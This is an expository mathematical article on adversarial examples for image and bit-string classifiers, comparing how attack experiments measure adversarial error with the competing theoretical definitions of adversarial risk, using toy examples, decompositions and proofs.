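# Measured adversarial error and theoretical adversarial risk: when the two are equal

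## Measured adversarial error and adversarial risk

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. For example, a change to a photograph that is too small for a person to notice can turn the classifier's answer from "cat" to "truck". Experimenters attack a trained classifier and count its errors to get a measured adversarial error. Theorists study adversarial risk, the probability that some error lies within a small distance of a random input, and prove theorems about how low it can go. Whether the two numbers are equal depends on the strength of the attack, the size of the test set, and whether a small change to an input can change its correct label, but papers often compare them as if they were one quantity.

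### Classifiers, distances and attacks

A classifier is a function $h$ that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to each input $x$. In CIFAR-10, a widely used benchmark of small colour photographs, each input is a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each pixel in a 32 by 32 grid. There are ten labels, such as "frog" and "ship". Inputs come from a data distribution $D$, which determines how likely each input is. Nobody can write down $D$ for photographs, but a test set serves as a sample from it. The ground truth $c$ is the function that assigns the correct label to every input, including inputs no one has seen.

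The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is an error rate. On unaltered inputs, that average is the standard risk, $\Pr_{x\sim D}[h(x)\neq c(x)]$.

Judging whether a change is small requires a metric, a rule for the distance between two inputs. For images, the common choices are the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the largest change to any single colour value, and the $\ell_2$ distance, the ordinary straight-line distance. For strings of bits, *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) uses the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. The perturbation ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$ is the set of all inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, including $x$ itself.

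A typical setting for CIFAR-10 is $\ell_\infty$ distance with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each of an image's 3,072 values may move up or down by as many as 8 steps. A single ball can therefore contain up to $17^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{3780}$.

An attack takes an input and its label and returns a point in the $\varepsilon$-ball around the input, intended to make the classifier err. Most evaluations assume a white-box attacker, one who knows the classifier completely. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that $\varepsilon$ is kept small because a small enough change should not alter the true class, so the classifier's answer should not change either.

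### How an experiment produces its number

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that gives every classifier the same test, using a typical procedure. The evaluator takes a test set of images, each with its recorded label, and fixes a metric and a radius. An attack then searches the ball around each image for a point where the classifier's output differs from the recorded label. The robust accuracy is the share of images on which this search fails, and the measured adversarial error is the remaining share.

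The search cannot be exhaustive, so RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent. This method computes how the classifier's output responds to a change in each colour value, takes a step in the direction that most favours a wrong answer, moves the image back into the ball if the step took it outside, and repeats. The third attack looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign the image to a chosen wrong class. The last, Square Attack, makes changes by trial and error and needs no access to the classifier's internals. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier ones found no error.

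An image therefore counts against the classifier if any of the four attacks succeeds. Carlini and colleagues recommend this over reporting the best single attack, and the difference can be large. If two attacks succeed on separate fifths of the test set, the combined error is 40%, twice the error from either attack alone.

In symbols, let the test set hold $m$ inputs $x_i$ with recorded labels $y_i$, and let $A(x_i,y_i)$ be the point that the attack returns, with the rule that it returns $x_i$ itself if the classifier already errs there. The measured adversarial error is

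$$\hat M=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbf 1\{h(A(x_i,y_i))\neq y_i\},$$

where the symbol $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compiled the figures for 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers on the leaderboard at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255. The most robust classifies 93.6% of images correctly when they are clean and 75.28% under attack, so its measured adversarial error is 24.72%, nearly four times its error on clean images. The mean measured adversarial error over all 98 classifiers is 46.56%.

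Papers define "attack success rate" differently. Carlini and colleagues note that some count an attack as successful only if the classifier was right about the original input. Suppose a classifier errs on 10 of 100 clean images and an attack breaks 27 of the other 90. The measured adversarial error is 37%, while the success rate on initially correct images is 30%. Only the 37% can match the theoretical adversarial risk, which also counts inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack.

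The evaluator compares the model's output on the altered image with the label of the original image, because a dataset has labels only for its own images and not for the countless altered versions of them. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) calls the alternative, a comparison with the true label of the altered input, "typically not measurable".

### The quantity in the theorems

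Many theorems about the limits of robustness use exactly that alternative. Diochnos and colleagues define what they call the error-region risk as

$$R_{\mathrm{ER}}=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\text{some } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x \text{ has } h(x')\neq c(x')\big].$$

The error region is the set of all inputs on which the classifier is wrong. The error-region risk is the probability that a random input lands in this set once it is enlarged by $\varepsilon$ in every direction. When $\varepsilon=0$, this probability is the standard risk.

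The definition requires only that an error exist in the ball, and the formula includes neither an attack nor a test set. Diochnos and colleagues point out that finding the error may be computationally infeasible even when it exists.

The name "adversarial risk" does not settle which label the theorist has in mind. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, observe that the field has no agreed definition and that this makes results hard to compare. A recent statistical paper, by Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, defines the worst-case risk as

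$$\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{x'}\mathbf 1\{h(x')\neq Y\}\Big],$$

where $x'$ ranges over the ball and $Y$ is the label that came with the original input. The supremum, or largest value, of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 equals 1 as soon as a single point of the ball gives 1. So this average is again a probability that an error exists, only now an error means disagreement with the original label. In the terms of Diochnos and colleagues this is the corrupted-instance risk, $R_{\mathrm{CI}}$. (A third variant, prediction-change risk, compares $h(x')$ with $h(x)$ and uses no true label at all.)

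### The difference as a sum of three terms

Write $R_A$ for the error rate that the attack $A$ would produce on an unlimited supply of test inputs from $D$. Then

$$R_{\mathrm{ER}}-\hat M=\underbrace{(R_{\mathrm{ER}}-R_{\mathrm{CI}})}_{\text{label term}}+\underbrace{(R_{\mathrm{CI}}-R_A)}_{\text{attack shortfall}}+\underbrace{(R_A-\hat M)}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

The intermediate quantities cancel, so the equation holds for every classifier and every attack. The last term is sampling error only if the test inputs are independent draws from $D$ and their recorded labels are correct.

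The label term can be positive, negative or zero. It is zero if small perturbations never change the true label, because the original and altered inputs then have the same true label.

The attack shortfall is never negative, because every error an attack finds is a real one. It is zero for an optimal attack, which finds an error in the ball whenever there is one. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues call the shortfall the model's "obscurity" to the attack and show that it can be very large. One ImageNet defence kept 75% accuracy under the attack in its original evaluation, but a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 0%.

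The sampling error can be positive or negative and averages to zero over repeated draws of the test set. Its likely size depends on the number of test images, $m$. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to fall from its expectation, to bound the sampling error for a fixed classifier by $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2m}$. At 95% confidence ($\delta=0.05$), the bound is 1.4 percentage points for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and 12 points for the 128 images that *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) used for quick evaluations.

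In a toy example, the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon=0.05$. The true label is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 up, but the classifier switches from 0 to 1 at 0.6.

- The classifier errs between 0.5 and 0.6. Every input from 0.45 to 0.65 has one of those errors within reach, so the error-region risk is 0.20.
- An input at 0.47 has true label 0, and the classifier answers 0 everywhere within 0.05 of it. No perturbation makes the answer differ from the original label. Only the inputs from 0.5 to 0.65 count towards the corrupted-instance risk, which is 0.15.
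- Suppose the attack is weak and tries shifts of at most 0.02. It finds errors for inputs from 0.5 to 0.62, a rate of 0.12.
- Suppose, finally, that in a test set of 1,000 inputs 130 happen to fall in that range. The experiment reports 0.13.

The report is 0.07 below the error-region risk. The label term contributes 0.05, the attack shortfall 0.03, and the sampling error −0.01.

Now suppose the classifier is perfect and switches at 0.5. Its error region is empty, so its error-region risk is 0. Its corrupted-instance risk is 0.10, because every input between 0.45 and 0.55 can be moved across the boundary, where the classifier labels the new point correctly but that label is wrong for the original input. The label term is therefore −0.10. An attack that did nothing would give a measured error of 0, which equals the error-region risk because the attack's shortfall of 0.10 cancels the label term.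 A measured error can therefore equal a theoretical risk without measuring the same thing.

### Why the distinction matters

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing two success rates for attacks on generative AI systems is meaningful only if comparing the underlying probabilities that those rates estimate would be. They give the analogy of a drug trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Adding patients would not fix that comparison. The label term is a similar mismatch, because stronger attacks and larger test sets reduce the other two terms but leave it unchanged.

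The mismatch bears on the conclusions of Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019). In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, they estimated from image data how low a classifier's error-region risk could be, given its standard risk, and listed these estimates beside attack success rates from the literature. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the estimated limit was 29.21%, while a well-known robust classifier had a reported attack success rate of 52.96%. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the figures at radius 0.3 were 8.28% and 10.70%. They took the MNIST result as a sign that the classifier was already close to the limit, and the CIFAR-10 gap as a sign that better classifiers may be possible or that something else keeps classifiers from reaching the limit.

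The limits concern error-region risk, while the success rates measure agreement with the original label. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that the two definitions coincide if the ground truth is robust to small perturbations, so their reading depends on that condition. The decomposition shows what could go wrong without it. A better attack could only widen the CIFAR-10 gap of 23.75 points. Apart from sampling error, only a negative label term could narrow that gap, and closing it would take a very large one. The MNIST gap is only 2.42 points, so a negative label term of that size would remove it.

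The opposite mistake is to treat a low measured error as refuting a theorem. For uniformly random strings of 10,000 bits, Diochnos and colleagues calculate that any classifier with a standard risk of 1% reaches an error-region risk of 50% once an adversary may flip about 117 bits. Measuring an error of 20% in an attack within that budget would not contradict this result. The attack may have missed some errors, or many of the errors may be at points where the true label has changed but the classifier's answer has not. Comparing the classifier's answer with the original label counts those points as correct.

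## Three definitions of adversarial risk, and which one an attack experiment measures

Diochnos and colleagues sorted the literature's definitions of adversarial risk by the label they compare with the classifier's answer on an altered input $x'$. With $B_\varepsilon(x)$ for the perturbation ball around $x$, the three risks are

$$\begin{aligned}
R_{\mathrm{ER}}&=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\exists x'\in B_\varepsilon(x):\ h(x')\neq c(x')\big] &&\text{(error-region)}\\
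R_{\mathrm{CI}}&=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\exists x'\in B_\varepsilon(x):\ h(x')\neq c(x)\big] &&\text{(corrupted-instance)}\\
R_{\mathrm{PC}}&=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\exists x'\in B_\varepsilon(x):\ h(x')\neq h(x)\big] &&\text{(prediction-change)}
\end{aligned}$$

Learning theorists have other names for two of these definitions. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) call error-region risk "exact in the ball", because a classifier avoids it at $x$ only by matching the truth exactly throughout the ball. They call corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball", because a classifier avoids it at $x$ only by giving every point in the ball the same label, $c(x)$.

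### The definitions on a line

In the earlier toy example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label switches from 0 to 1 at 0.5, and $\varepsilon=0.05$. If the classifier now switches at 0.7, it errs on inputs between 0.5 and 0.7, so its standard risk is 0.20.

- Every input from 0.45 to 0.75 has an error within reach, so the error-region risk is 0.30.
- Inputs from 0.5 to 0.7 count towards the corrupted-instance risk without any perturbation. Inputs from 0.7 to 0.75 have true label 1 and can move below 0.7, where the classifier answers 0. Inputs from 0.45 to 0.5 do not count, because their true label is 0 and so is every answer within reach. The corrupted-instance risk is 0.25.
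- The answer can change only for inputs within 0.05 of the switch at 0.7, so the prediction-change risk is 0.10.

The perfect classifier, which switches at 0.5, has an error-region risk of 0 and a corrupted-instance risk of 0.10, as before. Its prediction-change risk is also 0.10. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) points out that the corrupted-instance and prediction-change definitions are the same for a perfect classifier, since $h(x)=c(x)$ everywhere.

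Error-region risk is larger than corrupted-instance risk for the classifier that switches at 0.7, and smaller for the perfect one. Gourdeau and colleagues note that neither bounds the other in general, and the two can differ even for a classifier that never errs on clean inputs. Suppose all the inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, the true label still switches from 0 to 1 at 0.5, and the classifier always answers 0. Its standard risk and corrupted-instance risk are both 0. But an adversary can move a tenth of the inputs, those from 0.45 up, to points where the true label is 1 and the classifier still answers 0, so the error-region risk is 0.10.

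### Counting only errors that leave the true label unchanged

Corrupted-instance risk penalises a classifier for answering correctly at a point where the true label has changed. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed a definition without this penalty. It uses a reference classifier $g$, which for images would be human vision. A perturbation is adversarial only if it meets all of these conditions:

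- It has size at most $\varepsilon$.
- The classifier agrees with $g$ on the original input.
- The reference $g$ gives the original and the altered input the same label.
- The classifier gives the altered input a different one.

If $g$ is the ground truth $c$, the resulting risk, called the label-preserving risk here, is

$$R_{\mathrm{LP}}=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\exists x'\in B_\varepsilon(x):\ c(x')=c(x),\ h(x')\neq c(x)\big]-\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[h(x)\neq c(x)\big].$$

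Subtracting the standard risk removes inputs on which the classifier errs without an attack. In the example on the line, only the inputs from 0.7 to 0.75 remain, so the label-preserving risk is 0.05. Adding the standard risk back gives 0.25, the probability that the ball contains a label-preserving error. This sum cannot exceed the error-region risk or the corrupted-instance risk, because a label-preserving error counts under both definitions.

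| Classifier | Standard | Error-region | Corrupted-instance | Prediction-change | Label-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Switches at 0.5 (the truth) | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Always answers 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The choice of definition affects whether robustness and accuracy conflict. Suggala and colleagues studied classifiers that minimise the standard risk plus $\lambda$ times the adversarial risk. They placed no restriction on the classifier and took $g$ to be Bayes optimal, meaning that it has the lowest possible standard risk. With the label-preserving risk, every solution is also Bayes optimal, so robustness does not reduce accuracy. If the adversarial risk instead compares the prediction on the altered input with the original label, the same result holds only when some Bayes optimal classifier is constant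 on the ball around almost every input. Otherwise, a large enough $\lambda$ always produces a classifier with higher standard risk.

They illustrated this with inputs in two squares, each at least 1 away from the line midway between them. The labels were noisy enough that no classifier could have a standard risk below 0.3. They trained linear classifiers on 100,000 samples against the original labels. The standard risk stayed at 0.3 for $\ell_\infty$ radii up to 1, and rose at larger radii when $\lambda$ was large. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that confusing the definitions can produce claims that only seem to contradict each other. Claims for and against an unavoidable trade-off can be of this kind.

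Adversarial examples still exist under the narrower definition. Suggala and colleagues constructed a linear classifier whose standard risk is within 0.02 of the optimum but whose label-preserving risk is at least 0.95. The classifier puts tiny weights on many irrelevant features, so an attacker can change its answer by shifting all of those features slightly at once, without changing the true label.

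Later authors keep the requirement that the true label stay the same, but they differ from one another in how they treat clean errors. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires the classifier to be right about the original input. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) does not, and counts a clean error as an adversarial perturbation of size zero.

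In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) consider the case where an input's true label is the sign of a linear score. They require the perturbation to leave the score unchanged, which is stricter than requiring it to leave the label unchanged. The error from these "consistent" attacks is therefore a lower bound on the error from label-preserving attacks, and the usual robust error is an upper bound.

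Their formulas show how much the restriction can matter. For a linear classifier with noise-free labels and $\ell_2$ distance, a consistent attacker with radius $\varepsilon$ causes exactly as much error as an unrestricted attacker with radius $\varepsilon\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the true one. When $\theta$ is 30 degrees, the restriction halves the effective radius.

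### Why experiments measure corrupted-instance risk

An attack experiment uses the label recorded for the original input, so an optimal attack on unlimited, correctly labelled test data would give $R_{\mathrm{CI}}$. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) likewise defines robust accuracy as the share of test images for which the network gives the image's correct label at every point in the ball. One minus this share is the corrupted-instance risk on the test set.

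Liu prefers the corrupted-instance version because error-region risk requires true labels for the altered inputs, which are usually not available. Learning theory calls a request for the true label of a chosen point a membership query. Gourdeau and colleagues note that membership queries are enough to calculate the error-region loss when the inputs are bit strings, because each ball contains finitely many points. For real-valued inputs, the calculation could in principle require checking infinitely many points.

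More test data would not solve the problem, and two functions from a proof by Gourdeau and colleagues show why. The inputs are strings whose first two bits always agree. The true function could be $c_1$, which returns the first bit, or $c_2$, which returns the second. Both give the same label to every string that can occur in the data. Suppose a classifier returns the first bit, and an adversary can flip one bit of the input.

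The corrupted-instance risk is 1 whichever function is the truth, because flipping the first bit always makes the answer differ from the recorded label. The error-region risk is 0 if the truth is $c_1$ and 1 if the truth is $c_2$, because in the second case flipping either of the first two bits makes the functions disagree. An experimenter cannot determine which value of the error-region risk is right from any amount of labelled data from this distribution.

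An experimenter who has a formula for the true class can recompute it after each perturbation, which is more accurate than reusing the original label. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) did this in its synthetic task, where sums over groups of inputs determine the true class. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the prediction changed and the true class did not. For their realistic task, they used the original label.

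### Corrupted-instance risk as clean errors plus changed predictions

Corrupted-instance risk is never more than the standard risk plus the prediction-change risk:

$$R_{\mathrm{CI}}\le \Pr_{x\sim D}[h(x)\neq c(x)]+R_{\mathrm{PC}}.$$

To prove this, take any input $x$ that counts towards $R_{\mathrm{CI}}$, so that some $x'$ in its ball has $h(x')\neq c(x)$. If $h(x)\neq c(x)$, then $x$ is a clean error and counts towards the standard risk. Otherwise $h(x)=c(x)$, so $h(x')\neq h(x)$ and $x$ counts towards the prediction-change risk. By the union bound, $R_{\mathrm{CI}}$ is therefore at most the sum of these two risks.

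The converse also holds, so $R_{\mathrm{CI}}$ is exactly the probability of that union. A clean error counts towards $R_{\mathrm{CI}}$ with $x'=x$. If the classifier makes two different predictions within the ball, at least one differs from $c(x)$. On the line, the inputs from 0.65 to 0.7 are clean errors whose prediction can also be changed, so the corrupted-instance risk is $0.20+0.10-0.05=0.25$.

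Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this result for two classes in which the label may be partly random. They call the probability that the classifier's answer changes somewhere in the ball the boundary susceptibility probability, $B_r$, where $r$ is the radius. It is the same quantity as the prediction-change risk. Let $\mathcal E_0$ be the amount by which the classifier's standard risk exceeds the lowest possible standard risk, and let $\mathcal E_r$ be the amount by which its worst-case risk exceeds that same minimum. Then

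$$\tfrac12(\mathcal E_0+B_r)\ \le\ \mathcal E_r\ \le\ \mathcal E_0+B_r.$$

When the input determines the label, the lowest possible standard risk is 0 and the right-hand inequality is the bound above. The following example shows that the factor of one half on the left cannot be improved. If every label is a fair coin toss, all classifiers have a standard risk of 0.5, so $\mathcal E_0=0$. A classifier whose answer changes somewhere near every input has $B_r=1$ and a worst-case risk of 1, so $\mathcal E_r=0.5$.

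Zhang and colleagues also derive an exact formula from earlier work. It replaces $B_r$ with the probability that the classifier is right about an input and a perturbation can change its answer. This corresponds to the usual count in experiments, which adds the number of clean errors to the number of initially correct images that an attack breaks. Zhang and colleagues use $B_r$ in their proofs because, for a given classifier, it depends only on the distribution of the inputs and not on the labels.

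Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that the three definitions are nearly equivalent in practice, because accurate classifiers are usually right about the original input and small perturbations almost never change the correct label. Accuracy alone limits one of the differences, since corrupted-instance risk exceeds prediction-change risk by at most the standard risk. For example, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's compilation has 6.4% clean errors and 24.72% measured adversarial error, so an equally strong attack aimed at changing the prediction would succeed on between 18.32% and 24.72% of the images. Accuracy alone does not limit how much error-region risk can differ from the other two, because that also depends on how the correct label changes near the data.

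### Monotone conjunctions

Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on a problem simple enough to solve exactly. A monotone conjunction is a function that returns 1 if every bit in a chosen set is 1, and returns 0 otherwise. Both the truth $c$ and the classifier $h$ are monotone conjunctions, possibly of different bits, and the inputs are uniformly random strings. Write $|c|$ and $|h|$ for the numbers of bits, or variables, that the functions use. The robustness under each definition is the average number of bits an adversary must flip to produce an adversarial example:

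- For prediction change, it is exactly $|h|/2+2^{-|h|}$.
- For corrupted instances, it is between $|h|/4$ and $|h|+1/2$.
- For the error region, it is between $\min(|h|,|c|)/16$ and $1+\min(|h|,|c|)$, unless $h=c$, when no error exists and it is infinite.

For a classifier of 20 variables and a target of 2, changing the prediction takes about 10 flips on average, while reaching an error takes at most 3. A random string has zeros at about half of the classifier's 20 variables, and the adversary must flip all of those zeros to change the prediction from 0 to 1. To reach an error, the adversary can instead make the true label 1 by setting the target's two variables to 1, which takes at most 2 flips. The classifier still predicts 0 unless all 20 of its variables are also 1, in which case one more flip can produce an error.

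The theorems give exact risks if the classifier's 20 variables include the target's 2. The true label is 1 for a quarter of all strings, but the classifier almost always outputs 0, so its standard risk is about 25%. If the adversary can flip up to 3 bits, the prediction-change risk is 0.13%, the corrupted-instance risk is 25.03%, and the error-region risk is 100%, because every string is within three flips of an error. An optimal attack on unlimited test data would measure 25.03%, barely more than the standard risk. Most of the errors within reach are at points where the true label has changed from 0 to 1 but the classifier still outputs 0, which matches the original label.

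The gap also appears for very accurate classifiers. Diochnos and colleagues ran a standard learning algorithm, FIND-S, on 100-bit strings. FIND-S starts with a conjunction of all 100 variables and removes any variable that is 0 in a training example with label 1. When the target has 20 or more variables, at most one string in a million has label 1. The 7,232 training examples almost never included such a string, so the learned classifier kept all 100 variables.

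The learned classifier's standard risk was below 0.01%. Averaged over 500 runs, an adversary needed about 50 flips to change the prediction or contradict the original label. To reach an error, it needed only about half as many flips as there were variables in the target, or about 10 for a target of 20 variables. With an algorithm restricted to conjunctions of at most 8 variables, the three averages were almost equal for targets of 20 or more variables. The size of the gap therefore depends on the learned classifier as well as on the task.

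### The case for each definition

Diochnos and colleagues favour error-region risk because they think an adversarial example should be an input that the classifier gets wrong, and only this one of their three definitions guarantees that. Under it, a classifier identical to the true function has no adversarial risk at any radius, whereas under the corrupted-instance definition the true function can have the maximum risk. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which return 1 if the number of ones among a chosen set of bits is odd. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so the true function has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 at a radius of one flip.

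A classifier that ignores its input can have a lower corrupted-instance risk than the true function. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, proves that this happens for every monotone conjunction on uniformly random strings. For a conjunction of two variables and an attacker who can flip one bit, the true function has a corrupted-instance risk of 0.75, while a classifier that always answers 0 has a risk of 0.25. Training to minimise corrupted-instance risk would therefore favour the constant classifier over the true function.

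The main argument for corrupted-instance risk is that an evaluator can calculate the loss at a labelled input for any perturbation. The definition also applies when identical inputs can have different labels, so that no ground-truth function exists. In some applications, the original label is the one that matters. If dirt on a camera lens alters the image of a road sign, the car should respond to what the sign shows, whatever the altered image looks like.

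Corrupted-instance risk also allows stronger learning guarantees. Gourdeau cites 2019 results by Montasser and colleagues that guarantee robust learning under this definition without any assumption about the data distribution. Under the error-region definition, such a guarantee is impossible for all but trivial classes of functions, even when the adversary can flip only one bit.

Every string is within one flip of a point where $c_1$ and $c_2$ disagree, and any classifier must disagree with at least one of them there. Its error-region risks against the two functions therefore add up to at least 1, so one of these risks is at least 0.5. The training data cannot show which function is the true one, so a guarantee of low corrupted-instance risk does not carry over to error-region risk.

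Prediction-change risk requires no true labels, so an evaluator can estimate it by attacking unlabelled inputs. However, a constant classifier scores perfectly. Wang and colleagues rejected it as a measure of overall performance because a network that always makes the same incorrect prediction would satisfy it. It gives information about correctness only when combined with the standard risk, as in the bound above. Theorists can also use it to study perfect classifiers, which error-region limits don't cover. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite one such result by Shafahi and colleagues.

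Label-preserving risk comes closest to the everyday idea of an adversarial example, a change that fools the classifier but would not fool a person. It gives the reference classifier a score of 0 without rewarding other classifiers for ignoring changes that alter the correct label. But measuring it requires the reference classifier's label at every altered point, and experimenters can't measure error-region risk for the same reason. Label-preserving risk also subtracts clean errors, so a classifier that is wrong about every input scores 0 too. Suggala and colleagues therefore minimise it jointly with the standard risk.

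Gourdeau concludes that the choice of definition should depend on the task. Corrupted-instance risk suits problems where the classes are well separated, so few inputs lie near a true boundary. Error-region risk is more relevant when many inputs may lie near a true boundary and the classifier's label should change where the true label does.

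## Why the strongest attack's expected error equals the average worst-case error

Corrupted-instance risk takes the worst point in each ball and then averages over the inputs. An experimenter works in the other order, running one attack on every input, averaging the results and keeping the attack with the highest average. The two orders lead to the same number if

$$\sup_{A}\ \mathbb E\big[\ell(A(x,y),y)\big]=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\ell(x',y)\Big].$$

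Here $\ell(x',y)$ is the loss when the classifier receives $x'$ and the recorded label is $y$. On the left, $A$ ranges over all white-box attack rules. With the 0-1 loss, the right side is $R_{\mathrm{CI}}$ and the left side is the highest error rate $R_A$ that any attack could reach on unlimited data. If the identity holds, attacks can make the shortfall $R_{\mathrm{CI}}-R_A$ arbitrarily small, and an optimal attack, if one exists, makes it zero.

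Any attack rule $A$ chooses a point $A(x,y)$ in the ball $B_\varepsilon(x)$, so $\ell(A(x,y),y)\le\sup_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\ell(x',y)$ for every input. Averaging over inputs shows that no rule's expected error can exceed the average worst-case error, which proves one half of the identity.

For finitely many inputs, we can prove the other half by letting the rule send each input to the worst point in its ball. With a continuum of inputs, this requires uncountably many separate choices, and the inputs on which the rule succeeds may form a set too irregular to have a probability. Only measurable sets have probabilities. The usual ones are the Borel sets, which are built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions and intersections.

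The equality also requires an attacker who can choose a different change for each input. An attacker who must apply the same change to every input may cause a lower expected error.

### Building one rule that finds every reachable error

For the 0-1 loss, Pydi and Jog prove the harder half with a measurable selection theorem, which turns a separate choice at every input into one measurable function. They treat two classes, but the argument handles each label separately and works for any finite number of classes. Fix a label $y$. Let $\mu_y$ be the distribution of inputs with that label, and let $E_y$ be the set of points where the classifier's answer is not $y$. Assume $E_y$ is a Borel set.

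1. An input has an error in its ball exactly when it lies within $\varepsilon$ of a point of $E_y$. These inputs form the $\varepsilon$-expansion of $E_y$, written $E_y^{\oplus\varepsilon}=\bigcup_{e\in E_y}B_\varepsilon(e)$. The average worst-case loss for label $y$ is therefore $\mu_y(E_y^{\oplus\varepsilon})$.
2. Let $G$ be the set of all successful moves, meaning all pairs $(x,x')$ with $x'\in E_y$ and $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. This is a Borel set of pairs, and the inputs that appear first in some pair are exactly those in $E_y^{\oplus\varepsilon}$.
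3. The selection theorem gives a measurable function $\varphi$ that picks one successful move for every input in the expansion, so that $(x,\varphi(x))$ is always in $G$.
4. Outside the expansion, set $\varphi(x)=x$. The ball around such an input contains no error, so the input itself is not an error either.
5. The rule $\varphi$ now lands in $E_y$ exactly when it starts in $E_y^{\oplus\varepsilon}$. Its error rate on label $y$ is $\mu_y(\varphi^{-1}(E_y))=\mu_y(E_y^{\oplus\varepsilon})$, which is the average worst-case loss from step 1.

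Averaging over the labels gives the identity, and the resulting rule is an optimal attack. The selection theorem that Pydi and Jog use guarantees only a rule whose loss is within $\delta$ of the worst case, for any chosen $\delta>0$. They choose $\delta=1/2$, which is enough because the loss is always 0 or 1, so any loss within $1/2$ of the worst case must equal it.

In the first toy example, where the true label switches at 0.5, the classifier switches at 0.6 and $\varepsilon=0.05$, an optimal rule subtracts 0.05 from every input with true label 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The inputs from 0.5 up to 0.65 are then misclassified, giving an error of 0.15, which matches the corrupted-instance risk.

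Linear classifiers also have an explicit optimal attack, as Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, show. Let the labels be $+1$ and $-1$, and let the classifier answer with the sign of a score $\theta^{\mathsf T}x+b$. The worst perturbation of $\ell_p$ size at most $\varepsilon$ changes the score to

$$\theta^{\mathsf T}x+b-y\,\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

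For the $\ell_\infty$ distance, $\|\theta\|_q$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The optimal attack moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the score of the correct label. Suppose a classifier of CIFAR-10-sized images has 3,072 weights, each $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. At $\varepsilon=8/255$, the attack changes each colour value by about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowers the score by 0.96.

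The same attack is optimal for every loss that falls as the score moves towards the correct label, including the cross-entropy loss common in training. For neural networks, Khim and Loh obtain only an upper bound on the worst case, by letting the adversary use a different perturbation for each path through the network, which a real attacker cannot do.

The proof also works for the other definitions of adversarial risk if we replace $E_y$ with the appropriate error set. For error-region risk, that set is the error region, regardless of the original label. An optimal attack therefore exists for that risk too, but an ordinary experiment would not count all of the attack's successes because it measures errors against the original labels.

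### A Borel set whose expansion is not Borel

Step 1 of the proof assumes that the expansion has a probability. Pydi and Jog show that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a Borel set whose $\varepsilon$-expansion is not Borel. Their construction starts from the known fact that some Borel sets inside a square have non-Borel projections onto the horizontal axis.

Take such a set $S$ in the square $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^2$ and call its shadow $S_1$. Bend the square onto half a cylinder of radius $\varepsilon$ by sending $(x_1,x_2)$ to $\big(x_1,\,x_2,\sqrt{\varepsilon^2-x_2^2}\big)$. The bent copy of $S$ is a Borel set in three-dimensional space. The squared distance from one of its points to the point $(t,0,0)$ on the cylinder's axis is

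$$(t-x_1)^2+x_2^2+(\varepsilon^2-x_2^2)=(t-x_1)^2+\varepsilon^2.$$

This is at most $\varepsilon^2$ only if $t=x_1$, so the expansion of the bent set meets the axis exactly in $S_1$. Since $S_1$ is not Borel, the expansion is not Borel either, because a Borel set would meet the axis in a Borel set.

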